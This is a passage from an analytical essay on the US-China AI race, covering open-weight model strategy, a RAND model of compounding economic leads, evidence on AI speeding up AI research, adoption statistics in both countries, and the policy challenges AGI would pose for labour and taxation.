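A Chinese company selling access to its model worldwide would need a lot of chips to serve customers, and many foreign firms would not want to send their data to China. If it publishes the model, customers supply the chips and keep their data. Chan says Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

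The Chinese government supports this approach because it cares about adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a strategy of using cheap models to enter developing countries and secure future customers. An Indonesian firm that has built its software around Alibaba's Qwen, for example, may find it easiest to rent computing from Alibaba too. For now the strategy brings in little money. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

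Free models limit how long an American company can profit from being ahead. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model that earns $200 million a month above its running costs until a free model catches up. The company loses $200 million if that takes four months, makes $200 million if it takes six, and makes $1.4 billion if it takes a year. Real customers don't all switch at once, so earnings would fall more gradually, but a company with a short lead still has to earn back its costs quickly.

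Publishing models makes it just as hard for China to profit from a lead. Any American cloud company can run a published Qwen model and keep the fees, and Beijing can't cut off a country that has already downloaded it. Davidson argues that a country must stop its technology from spreading if it wants to outgrow the rest of the world, but Chinese companies are publishing theirs. They give up little by doing so while they are behind, but a Chinese company that took the lead would have a strong reason to stop. Alibaba already kept Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of 2025, closed.

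Washington could forbid American companies to use Chinese models, but firms such as Airbnb would then have to pay more or switch to an American open model. Chan suggests paying American companies to publish stronger open models. That would win back some of the customers who now build on Qwen, but it would also give Chinese researchers better American models to study.

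## When a lead grows and when it closes

Export controls and copying change a lead from outside, but a lead can also grow or shrink by itself. It may grow because being ahead in AI makes it easier to get further ahead. Tobias Sytsma of RAND modelled this in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026), his term for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the rival can no longer catch up. Davidson's leader outgrows other countries because it starts with a larger economy, but Sytsma's model can start with two equal economies, either countries or blocs, and give one a head start in AI of three months to two years.

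### Three gaps and the income gap

Sytsma measures three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work the leader's economy gets out of AI for each human worker. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, counting chips, data centres and electricity together. Each gap is a natural logarithm, so 0 means the countries are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

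The income gap, y, is the difference in output per person:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Here k is the gap in ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, and 0.3 is roughly capital's usual share of income. If investors respond quickly to better technology, k soon equals x + z, and the income gap then does too.

Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h)

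dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The letters φ, ξ and ψ stand for the head start, which fades after the chosen period. Each λ shows how a gap would change if nothing else affected it. A negative λ means the gap closes, for instance because the follower copies the leader's technology. A positive λ₁ means the technology gap widens, because better AI helps to build better AI. The other letters link the gaps. Using AI widely improves it (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ).

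The term with τ slows deployment only when z is larger than h, meaning that the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. The leader also learns only from the AI it can run, so h replaces z in the technology equation.

### A worked case

Suppose hardware is plentiful, investment is quick and the head start is over. On its own, the technology gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year and the deployment gap at 0.3. But each gap also widens the other, and the strengths of these two effects, β and ρ, both equal c.

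A technology gap of 0.5 moves the deployment gap towards c/0.3 times that size, the level at which the technology gap adds to it as fast as it closes by itself. If c is 0.1, that level is a third of the technology gap, or about 0.17. A deployment gap of that size adds 0.017 a year to the technology gap, which loses 0.1 a year by itself, so the lead closes. If c is 0.3, the deployment gap settles at 0.5 and adds 0.15 a year to the technology gap. This is more than the 0.1 the technology gap loses, so the lead widens. The deployment gap then grows too, which widens the lead further.

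The lead closes if c² is less than 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, and widens once c passes about 0.245. It therefore closes in the weak case, where c² is 0.01, and widens in the strong one, where c² is 0.09. RAND's report gives the same rule in general form, that λ₁λ₂ must exceed βρ. It adds that λ₁ + λ₂ must be negative, which holds here because the sum is −0.5.

The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's if the leader begins about 65% ahead in both technology and deployment.

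| Years | Weak feedback (c = 0.1) | Strong feedback (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 19 |

With strong feedback, the ratio passes 100 after about 28 years. Each country behaves the same way in both columns, and neither has AI that improves itself. The starting lead is also the same, so its size doesn't determine whether the gap grows or closes.

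### Scarce hardware and slow investment

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is plentiful and whether investment is quick.

| | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment quick** | The lead grows if technology and deployment feed each other strongly enough | The lead grows if income buys hardware, and hardware improves technology, fast enough |
| **Investment slow** | Same rule, but the income gap opens later | No simple rule, because technology, hardware and capital all interact |

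A hardware shortage can let the follower catch up. In the strong-feedback example, suppose the leader runs short of chips, the hardware gap closes at 0.3 a year, and μ is 0.1, the top of the range in Sytsma's random simulations. The lead then widens only if βμ is larger than 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.04. If β is 0.3, βμ is 0.03 and the lead closes. If β is 0.5, βμ is 0.05 and the lead widens despite the shortage. In that case the shortage protects the leader, because only the richer country can afford more chips.

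If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the outcome but doesn't change it. With capital wearing out at 10% a year, the capital gap moves about 7% of the way each year towards the income gap implied by technology and deployment, so half of the adjustment takes around ten years. A follower could use those years to catch up, but the delay won't close a lead that the other feedbacks are widening.

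### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these letters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, each for 20 simulated years.

| Quantity | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap by itself (λ₁) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of how much AI could speed up software research |
| Deployment gap by itself (λ₂) | −0.36 to −0.09 | How fast people adopted smartphones |
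| Hardware gap by itself (λ₃) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use (β) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of better AI on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of income on hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.10 | Today's cloud spending up to a wartime-scale effort |

The lead closed in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% it was growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

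The share of leads that closed stayed between 20% and 24% whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start did raise the share of the extreme outcome, from 46% to 62% when investment was quick and from 39% to 58% when it was slow. In this model, a few extra months of lead help a country much more when its lead is already compounding than when its lead is closing.

The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of random draws make the technology gap self-reinforcing before the simulation starts. The 51% is therefore not an estimate of how likely domination is. Those draws account for 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which the technology gap tended to close, only 82, or about one in 20, reached it. In 80 of these, the leader reinvested its income in hardware. Only two relied purely on technology and deployment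 reinforcing each other, as in the worked case, because deployment usually outgrew the hardware before the gap reached 100-fold.

According to an essay on the results from RAND, runs with self-reinforcing technology typically took about ten years to reach a 100-fold income gap, though some took only three. The other 82 runs took a median of 14.5 years. For the gap to reach 100-fold in 20 years, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Moll and Imas expect growth to stay below 10% for the next 10 to 15 years, so they would have to reject many of these runs.

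### What the follower can do

Sytsma also simulated two responses by the follower, each beginning when the leader became five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and deployment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, purchasing rules and similar measures. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

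| Response | Technology gap self-reinforcing | Technology gap tends to close |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial does badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma made its effect small. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, while λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, so it turns the feedback negative only where the feedback was already weak. Acting earlier helps, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of these cases when it began soon after the gap opened.

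RAND concludes that timing matters more than force. The table only partly supports this, because when technology tended to close the gap by itself, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial at a five-fold gap. The case for acting early is stronger when AI is improving itself.

The follower might not have these tools. In the real race, the United States is ahead and also controls most of the supply of advanced chips, so the leader is the one that could carry out full-stack denial. China's closest equivalent is withholding rare earths, which caused trouble for American carmakers in 2025 but didn't stop anyone from training a model. The simulated policies would fit better if China pulled ahead through deployment and Washington had to respond.

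### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers. An economy can then expand by adding AI workers without running short of people, which strengthens every feedback that depends on deployment. He shows in an appendix that a lasting lead is still possible if AI is an imperfect substitute, but that the feedbacks are weaker while people do most of the work.

He also assumes that AI does what its owners intend. A leader that lost control of its systems could lose its lead and much else, so the results apply only to a race in which AI stays under control.

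Trade and copying enter the model only through the rates at which gaps close. The follower can't choose to buy the leader's AI as a service or sell the leader the machines it needs. The rates also stay constant, although a very large gap would give the follower more to copy and a stronger reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if catch-up sped up as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing without limit. The model also has only two countries, so no third country can side with the follower.

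### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

λ₁ determines most of the simulated outcomes, so the most important evidence is on whether AI speeds up its own development. The companies' own figures suggest that it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and Anthropic says AI cannot yet build its own successor. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models in-house had grown 100-fold in six months.

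The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported in November. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The statistical range for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

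The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR also found that people still direct the work, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

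Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

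Whether it compounds is a separate question from whether it has happened. A company could double its speed once and then continue at the new speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the company adds no more people or chips. They multiply three numbers together, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

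- **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of AI methods have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of better methods on ability.** When methods become 2.7 times as efficient, a model trained on the same compute scores about 6.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index.
- **The effect of a better model on research.** This is the number that nobody has measured well.

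For the product to reach 1, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or 15% more productive per point. Anthropic's engineers said in the spring of 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is probably an overestimate, and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

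A newer figure doesn't clearly change this. Staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If each point on Epoch AI's index raises productivity by 15%, productivity doubles in five points. The index normally rises by about 14 points a year, so a company improving twice as fast would gain five points in just over two months. If the two models are more than five points apart, the effect is still below 15% a point. But staff were estimating their own productivity, and experiments also need chips, so research as a whole has probably sped up by much less than 12 times.

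The loop could stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. If training a model takes ten days of one process and ten of another, and AI makes only the second 100 times faster, the total falls from 20 days to just over ten, and speeding up the second process further saves almost no time. AI might also get very good at tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would matter for hacking and software but would add much less to the income gap in Sytsma's model than a broad one would. METR, however, saw no major bottleneck likely to slow progress over the next year.

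Faster progress at one company also doesn't necessarily lengthen its country's lead. Sytsma got his highest λ₁ by assuming that only the leader automates its AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains after copying. But if Chinese companies are six months behind, they may get similar research assistants six months later. The lead would then stay at six months, but the gap in ability between American and Chinese models would grow. At 14 points a year, a six-month lead is seven points, and at twice that pace it is 14.

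### Whether use improves the models

The case for learning from deployment is much weaker. A company with many users sees where its model fails and can train on what it learns, but Sytsma found no evidence that would let him estimate how much this helps. Researchers also disagree about how much data of any kind matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite one view that most of what looks like better methods is really better data, and another that most new methods get more out of the same data.

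Even if data is crucial, it needn't come from users. Companies pay specialists to write and mark examples, and AI could help build the simulated tasks that later models practise on. A company could then improve its models without having the most customers. Users may matter more for physical work, since a robot's mistakes on a real factory floor are hard to simulate.

Wide use also brings in money, which can pay for more chips. Revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending. This cycle therefore depends largely on how much investors expect AI to earn, and it could slow suddenly if they changed their minds.

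The loop is barely visible so far at the scale of a whole country. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Consumers also appear to gain much more from chatbots than the developers earn in revenue. If users keep most of the benefit, as the third view predicts, developers have less to reinvest and the leader's advantage compounds more slowly.

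### Which feedbacks favour which country

Automating AI research would favour the United States. Automated researchers run on chips, so the American advantage in compute would become an advantage in researchers. China's large supply of trained people, which partly makes up for its shortage of chips today, would count for less. China might also recover less of the lead by copying. METR's evidence of acceleration came partly from three models that Anthropic had not released, and rivals can't distil a model without querying it. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give competitors little to copy until it sold the result, though staff who left could still take its ideas with them.

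The United States probably has a slight advantage in learning from how people use AI for office work. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how customers use the models on their servers, subject to their contracts and privacy rules. Publishing open-weight models wins Chinese developers users, but they learn almost nothing from how a foreign firm uses a model after downloading it. China may do better in factories, where it has far more robots to learn from.

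The two countries' strengths differ most in the hardware loop. In the essay on his report, Sytsma argues that China's capacity for large-scale deployment and construction could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. If so, he says, export controls aimed at frontier models may be "necessary but not sufficient". But his model combines chips, data centres and electricity in a single number, and China is strong in electricity and weak in advanced chips. The loop requires companies to turn income into hardware, but export controls prevent a Chinese company from buying enough processors even if it has money and electricity to spare.

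That link could recover if Chinese factories learned to make better chips, and the slower loop would give them time. A hardware-driven lead typically took 14.5 years in the simulations, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years. China's best chance of a compounding lead therefore depends on AI research not becoming self-sustaining in the United States during those years.

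## Which country is putting AI to work faster

Ding's theory and one of the feedback loops in Sytsma's model both depend on how widely a country uses AI. The United States probably uses it more in office work, although surveys conflict. China has far more of the robots and electricity that AI would need to run factories. Neither country has yet shown a large effect from AI on its total output.

### American firms

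Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any part of the business during the previous two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% said yes. The share reached 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied. At that pace, about eight points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. New technologies rarely spread at a steady rate, but firms have predicted their own use well so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put the share at 18% over the winter and reported that firms expected it to reach 22% within six months, which it did.

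The survey counts a three-person bakery and a supermarket chain as one firm each. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the winter figure from 18% to 32%. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that by October about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for marketing or bookkeeping. Among the largest firms, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of that jump must come from the wording. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super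 Intelligence" to comply with an order from Trump. The share of firms answering yes barely moved. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

Other American surveys give much higher numbers because they sample different people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Many of them work for large firms, and some probably use a chatbot without telling the person who fills in their firm's Census form. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, but owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new tools. Only 15% had fully integrated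 AI into their core operations, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026).

### Chinese users and firms

China's official internet research body, CNNIC, estimates that over 700 million people, more than half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua's earlier *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gave 602 million users in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. Growth has therefore slowed, from about 350 million new users in all of 2025 to roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026.

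These figures show little about how much people use AI or whether they use it at work. TechNode (2026) reports that the research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026, excluding AI built into phones and other software. These users averaged 183 minutes a month on the apps, or about six minutes a day.

Surveys that cover both countries disagree about which is ahead. The table shows three that CSIS compares.

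| Survey | What it measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI overall | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

The survey by SAS, which sells data software, also found the United States slightly ahead in fully putting AI into practice. That may be the more useful result, since an organisation can say it uses generative AI after one trial. McKinsey found almost no difference overall. Respondents in Greater China were more likely to use AI regularly only for work (25%, against 15% in North America), while those in North America were more likely to use it for both work and personal purposes (42% against 31%).

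Microsoft's percentage implies about 150 million Chinese users, a quarter of the number that CNNIC reported a month later. Children and pensioners can't account for a gap that large, so the two must define a user differently. Microsoft also relies largely on data from its own products, so it may miss people who use AI only inside Chinese apps. If CNNIC's figure is more accurate, a larger share of people may use AI in China than in the United States. But CNNIC has no matching American count, and its 50% isn't comparable with the Census Bureau's 25%, which is a share of firms rather than people.

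China's official figures for firms don't agree with one another either. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which doesn't explain what the rate measures. In the same week, the industry ministry said that over 30% of large industrial firms used AI, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Froman cites an estimate of more than 60% of large manufacturers by the end of 2025, about twice the ministry's figure for a year later.

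All three figures could be accurate if they count different things. The NDRC's rate might give more weight to big firms, or count an industry as soon as some of its firms use AI. The ministry's figure looks like the most conservative of the three and is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Census survey, though it leaves out offices, shops and small workshops. The incentives to report AI use also differ, since American firms gain nothing by telling the Census Bureau that they use it, while a Chinese firm may be hoping for a subsidy and a local official may have a target to meet.

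### How AI Plus works

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The government launched it in March 2024, in its annual work report to the national legislature. The main plan for the programme is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which was sent to every ministry and provincial government. It covers six fields, including science, industry and public services. Its target for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents is a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

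The document sets no 70% target for sectors or firms, although Froman describes the 2027 goal as building AI into 70% of key sectors. The smart devices covered by the document include AI phones, computers, cars and home appliances. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to the industry ministry, so China could make a lot of progress towards the target as people replace their phones. A factory that used AI to cut its scrap rate might not count towards the target.

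Ministries turn the document into plans for their own industries. The industry ministry's software plan, issued in October 2026, aims to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software firms by 2028 and produce 100 flagship AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). For factories, the government plans to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" as examples, according to CSET's translation of the policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

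Provinces and cities then choose what suits them. Chongqing, a manufacturing centre, has chosen robots and AI agents for particular industries. Local governments also pay for part of the programme, and several cities give firms vouchers towards renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $90 million) of these vouchers in 2025.

China's main tool for getting individual firms to adopt AI is the pilot base, a shared site where companies test AI before buying it. The country has more than 30 national pilot bases. In the city of Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, such as the programs that design parts and control production lines. It plans 20 demonstration uses, and the most successful are meant to become models for other firms. A small valve maker that can't risk experimenting on its only production line could first test AI scheduling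 at the base.

Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told Xinhua that many earlier AI applications never got beyond sample projects. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because the savings there are easy to measure, and he warns schools, hospitals and government offices against adopting it because it is fashionable. The programme could also stop at sample projects, because an official who has to show 20 demonstrations can do so without any neighbouring firm copying one. The benchmark enterprises will probably be firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

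### American measures

The US government has no equivalent target for AI use and leaves firms to decide whether to adopt it. JPMorganChase says American policy mainly helps companies build frontier AI, through faster energy permits for data centres, lighter regulation and support for Stargate, a private data centre project worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some measures do encourage the use of AI. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including robots, in the year they buy it. The AI Action Plan calls for places where firms can test AI under relaxed rules, and Utah and Texas have set up their own. The federal government also buys AI, and in 2025 OpenAI sold it ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Brookings points to new federal standards that could make AI agents safer to buy and easier to connect to other software.

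The closest American equivalent to a pilot base is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres in every state that helps small manufacturers adopt new technology. The Trump administration proposed ending its federal funding in 2025. An American valve maker could therefore get a generous tax deduction for a robot but no help choosing or installing it. Its Chinese competitor might get that help, but could also be pressured to buy something it doesn't need.

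### Robots, electricity and factories

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. It had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 robots that year, while American factories installed about 34,000.

But China also has far more factory workers, roughly 100 million compared with about 13 million. That works out to around 200 robots for every 10,000 workers in China and around 300 in the United States. The robot industry's federation puts China ahead because it counts far fewer Chinese workers. China therefore has more robots, but its factories are not necessarily more automated.

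Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint all day. AI could let them handle parts that arrive in different positions or switch between products without weeks of reprogramming. China has an advantage here because it has many factories where companies can try this, and firms that make robots cheaply. Brookings describes similar strengths in consumer products, such as cars with AI assistants, delivery drones and phones whose AI can order food by operating other apps. Such phones have already had trouble getting access to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. 24 Chasa reports that Chinese companies have developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot, which reflects a crowded industry but doesn't measure how many robots do useful work.

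China generated 9.5 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice the American total and almost a third of the world's. Its consumption rose by about 500 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024. American projects often have to wait for a grid connection. A typical American power plant that started operating in 2023 had applied to connect about five years earlier. In 2024 the main utility in northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre hub, warned that some big new sites could wait up to seven years. Chinese planners can build power stations, transmission lines and data centres together, and the government is steering computing towards western provinces, where land and power are cheap.

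A surplus of electricity helps only if there are chips to use it, and China is short of chips. In the United States, companies can increasingly buy chips faster than they can connect them to power. They can bypass the grid by building gas turbines beside their data centres, which costs more but takes less time. That seems easier than making advanced chips without the best chipmaking machines, so for the next few years electricity will probably constrain the United States less than chips constrain China.

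The value of these physical strengths depends on what AI turns out to be good at. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the Chinese economy and a tenth of the American one. If AI made factories 10% more productive, Chinese output would rise by about 2.5% and American output by 1%. Services make up about 57% of the Chinese economy and 80% of the American one, so the same improvement there would add about 5.7% in China and 8% in the United States. China also does about 28% of the world's manufacturing and the United States about 17%, so better factory AI would strengthen China's position in export markets. Today's AI is better at office work than factory work, which favours the United States.

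### Whether adoption raises output

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, also asked how much they used AI. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during those hours, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. We should expect small effects from such light use, and they tell us little about what heavy use would do.

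American small-business owners are more positive. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which 44% said AI had helped them financially, 27% saw no effect and 7.5% said it had mostly hurt. Revenue grew in 2025 at 68% of firms that used AI frequently and 37% of those that rarely or never did. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because firms that are doing well have more money and more reason to try new tools.

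Spending data suggest that a few American firms use AI very heavily and most hardly use it. The payments company Ramp tracks more than 85,000 American businesses, of which 56.8% paid for AI in October 2026, according to Inc. Russia. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median was $10,200 per employee, over 600 times as much. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from this group. Software engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose.

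Ramp's customers are more digital than the average American firm, so these figures probably overstate how many firms pay for AI. They also miss free use and personal subscriptions. But they do show that AI companies' fast-growing revenue is weak evidence of wide adoption, because it could triple if a few thousand technology and finance firms spent more, even if most other firms changed nothing. Customer support's share of the spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which is a sign of wider use.

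Sceptics about American adoption often cite a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project claiming that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots brought no measurable return. The report relied on 52 interviews, a small survey and public announcements, and it counted a pilot as a failure if it hadn't shown a clear effect on profit within months, a standard few new technologies would meet. Stronger evidence for the sceptics is that in May 2026, after years of investment made in expectation of a gain in national productivity, JPMorganChase still hadn't found one.

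There is less evidence about AI's effect on output in China. Yotzov and colleagues did not survey Chinese firms, and most official figures count users, projects or sales of AI. The industry ministry values the core AI industry at 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), but this measures what AI suppliers sell and doesn't show what their customers gain.

### Chinese price wars

Chinese firms also pay much less for AI. In May 2024 Chinese technology companies began cutting the price of using their models, and Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%. After a cut that large, a company needs 33 times as much use to earn the same revenue. By official count, daily use in China rose 300-fold, from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 30 trillion in mid-2025. But much of this was free use of apps such as ByteDance's Doubao, and China's AI companies still earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

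Chinese firms have long been less willing than American ones to pay for software subscriptions. CSIS also notes that they have been slow to move their computing to the cloud, which makes new software harder to install and update across a large company. Open-weight models suit firms that want to run everything on their own computers, but those firms need engineers who can maintain the models.

Subsidies encourage too many companies to enter the same industry. About 80% of the competition for Chinese government support is local, as cities back their own firms. Chinese companies now make electric vehicles in huge numbers, but the industry's total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. The same could happen in robots and AI.

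AI can raise a company's productivity without raising its profits. Suppose a battery factory uses AI to cut its costs by 5%, and its competitors do the same. If a price war then makes them all cut their prices by 5%, none of them earns more, even though each makes batteries with fewer resources. The gain goes to the buyers, many of them abroad. A survey asking Chinese executives whether AI had raised their profits would therefore understate its effect on productivity. American AI companies' revenue is misleading too, because it overstates how widely other firms use AI.

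But a firm with no profit has little money to reorganise around a new technology, and Ding expects most of the gain to come from that reorganisation. The state can pay instead, but according to CSIS, about a third of subsidised Chinese industries receive support for only one year. Rebuilding a factory around AI could easily take longer.

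## Which country can change its institutions faster

A hospital can buy an AI system to draft doctors' letters under existing law. Before the same system can prescribe drugs, the government has to decide whether software can hold a medical licence and who pays when it harms a patient. Employment law determines what the hospital owes the doctors it no longer needs, and the tax and benefit systems determine what those doctors live on. Medical schools have to decide how many students to admit. A country can lead in adopting AI without changing any of these rules, but it will get only the gains they allow.

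### Why AGI would need new rules

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the problem in terms of scarcity. Before the industrial revolution land was scarce and people were not, so most people earned barely enough to live on. Industry made labour the scarce input, and in rich countries pay rose about 20-fold along with output. AGI would end that scarcity. Korinek writes output as

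Y = A × F(K, L + M)

A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour, and M is the AI systems and robots that can do the same work. The equation adds L and M together, so an employer has no reason to prefer one to the other. If an AI system does an hour of bookkeeping for $2, no firm will pay a person more than $2 for that hour, however rich the country has become. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical job will follow soon after AGI. If they took decades, the bookkeeper could look for manual work in the meantime.

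Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. AGI then raises output to 150 but cuts total wages to 30.

| | Before AGI | After AGI, same rules | After AGI, 30% profit tax and income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income after tax and support | 42 | 21 | 42 |
| Owners' income after tax | 34 | 102 | 84 |
| Money left for public services | 24 | 27 | 24 |

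In this example, a country becomes 50% richer, but under the old rules its workers lose half their income. Doubling the profit tax and paying part of the revenue to workers restores their income and still leaves the owners with about two and a half times what they had. The example leaves out the chance that owners would move their profits abroad, which would be a serious problem for a country that buys its AI from a foreign company.

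Falling wages would hurt the American budget more directly than the Chinese one. Individual income tax brings in about half of US federal revenue but only about 8% of tax revenue in China, which relies more on value-added tax. But both countries pay for pensions and health care partly from contributions on wages, so neither could leave its system as it is.

Korinek's list of eight policy challenges also includes education and competition law. A 45-year-old accountant may have a skill that nobody will pay for, and schools may still be teaching it to teenagers. Competition law would have to restrain suppliers who raise their prices once customers depend on them.

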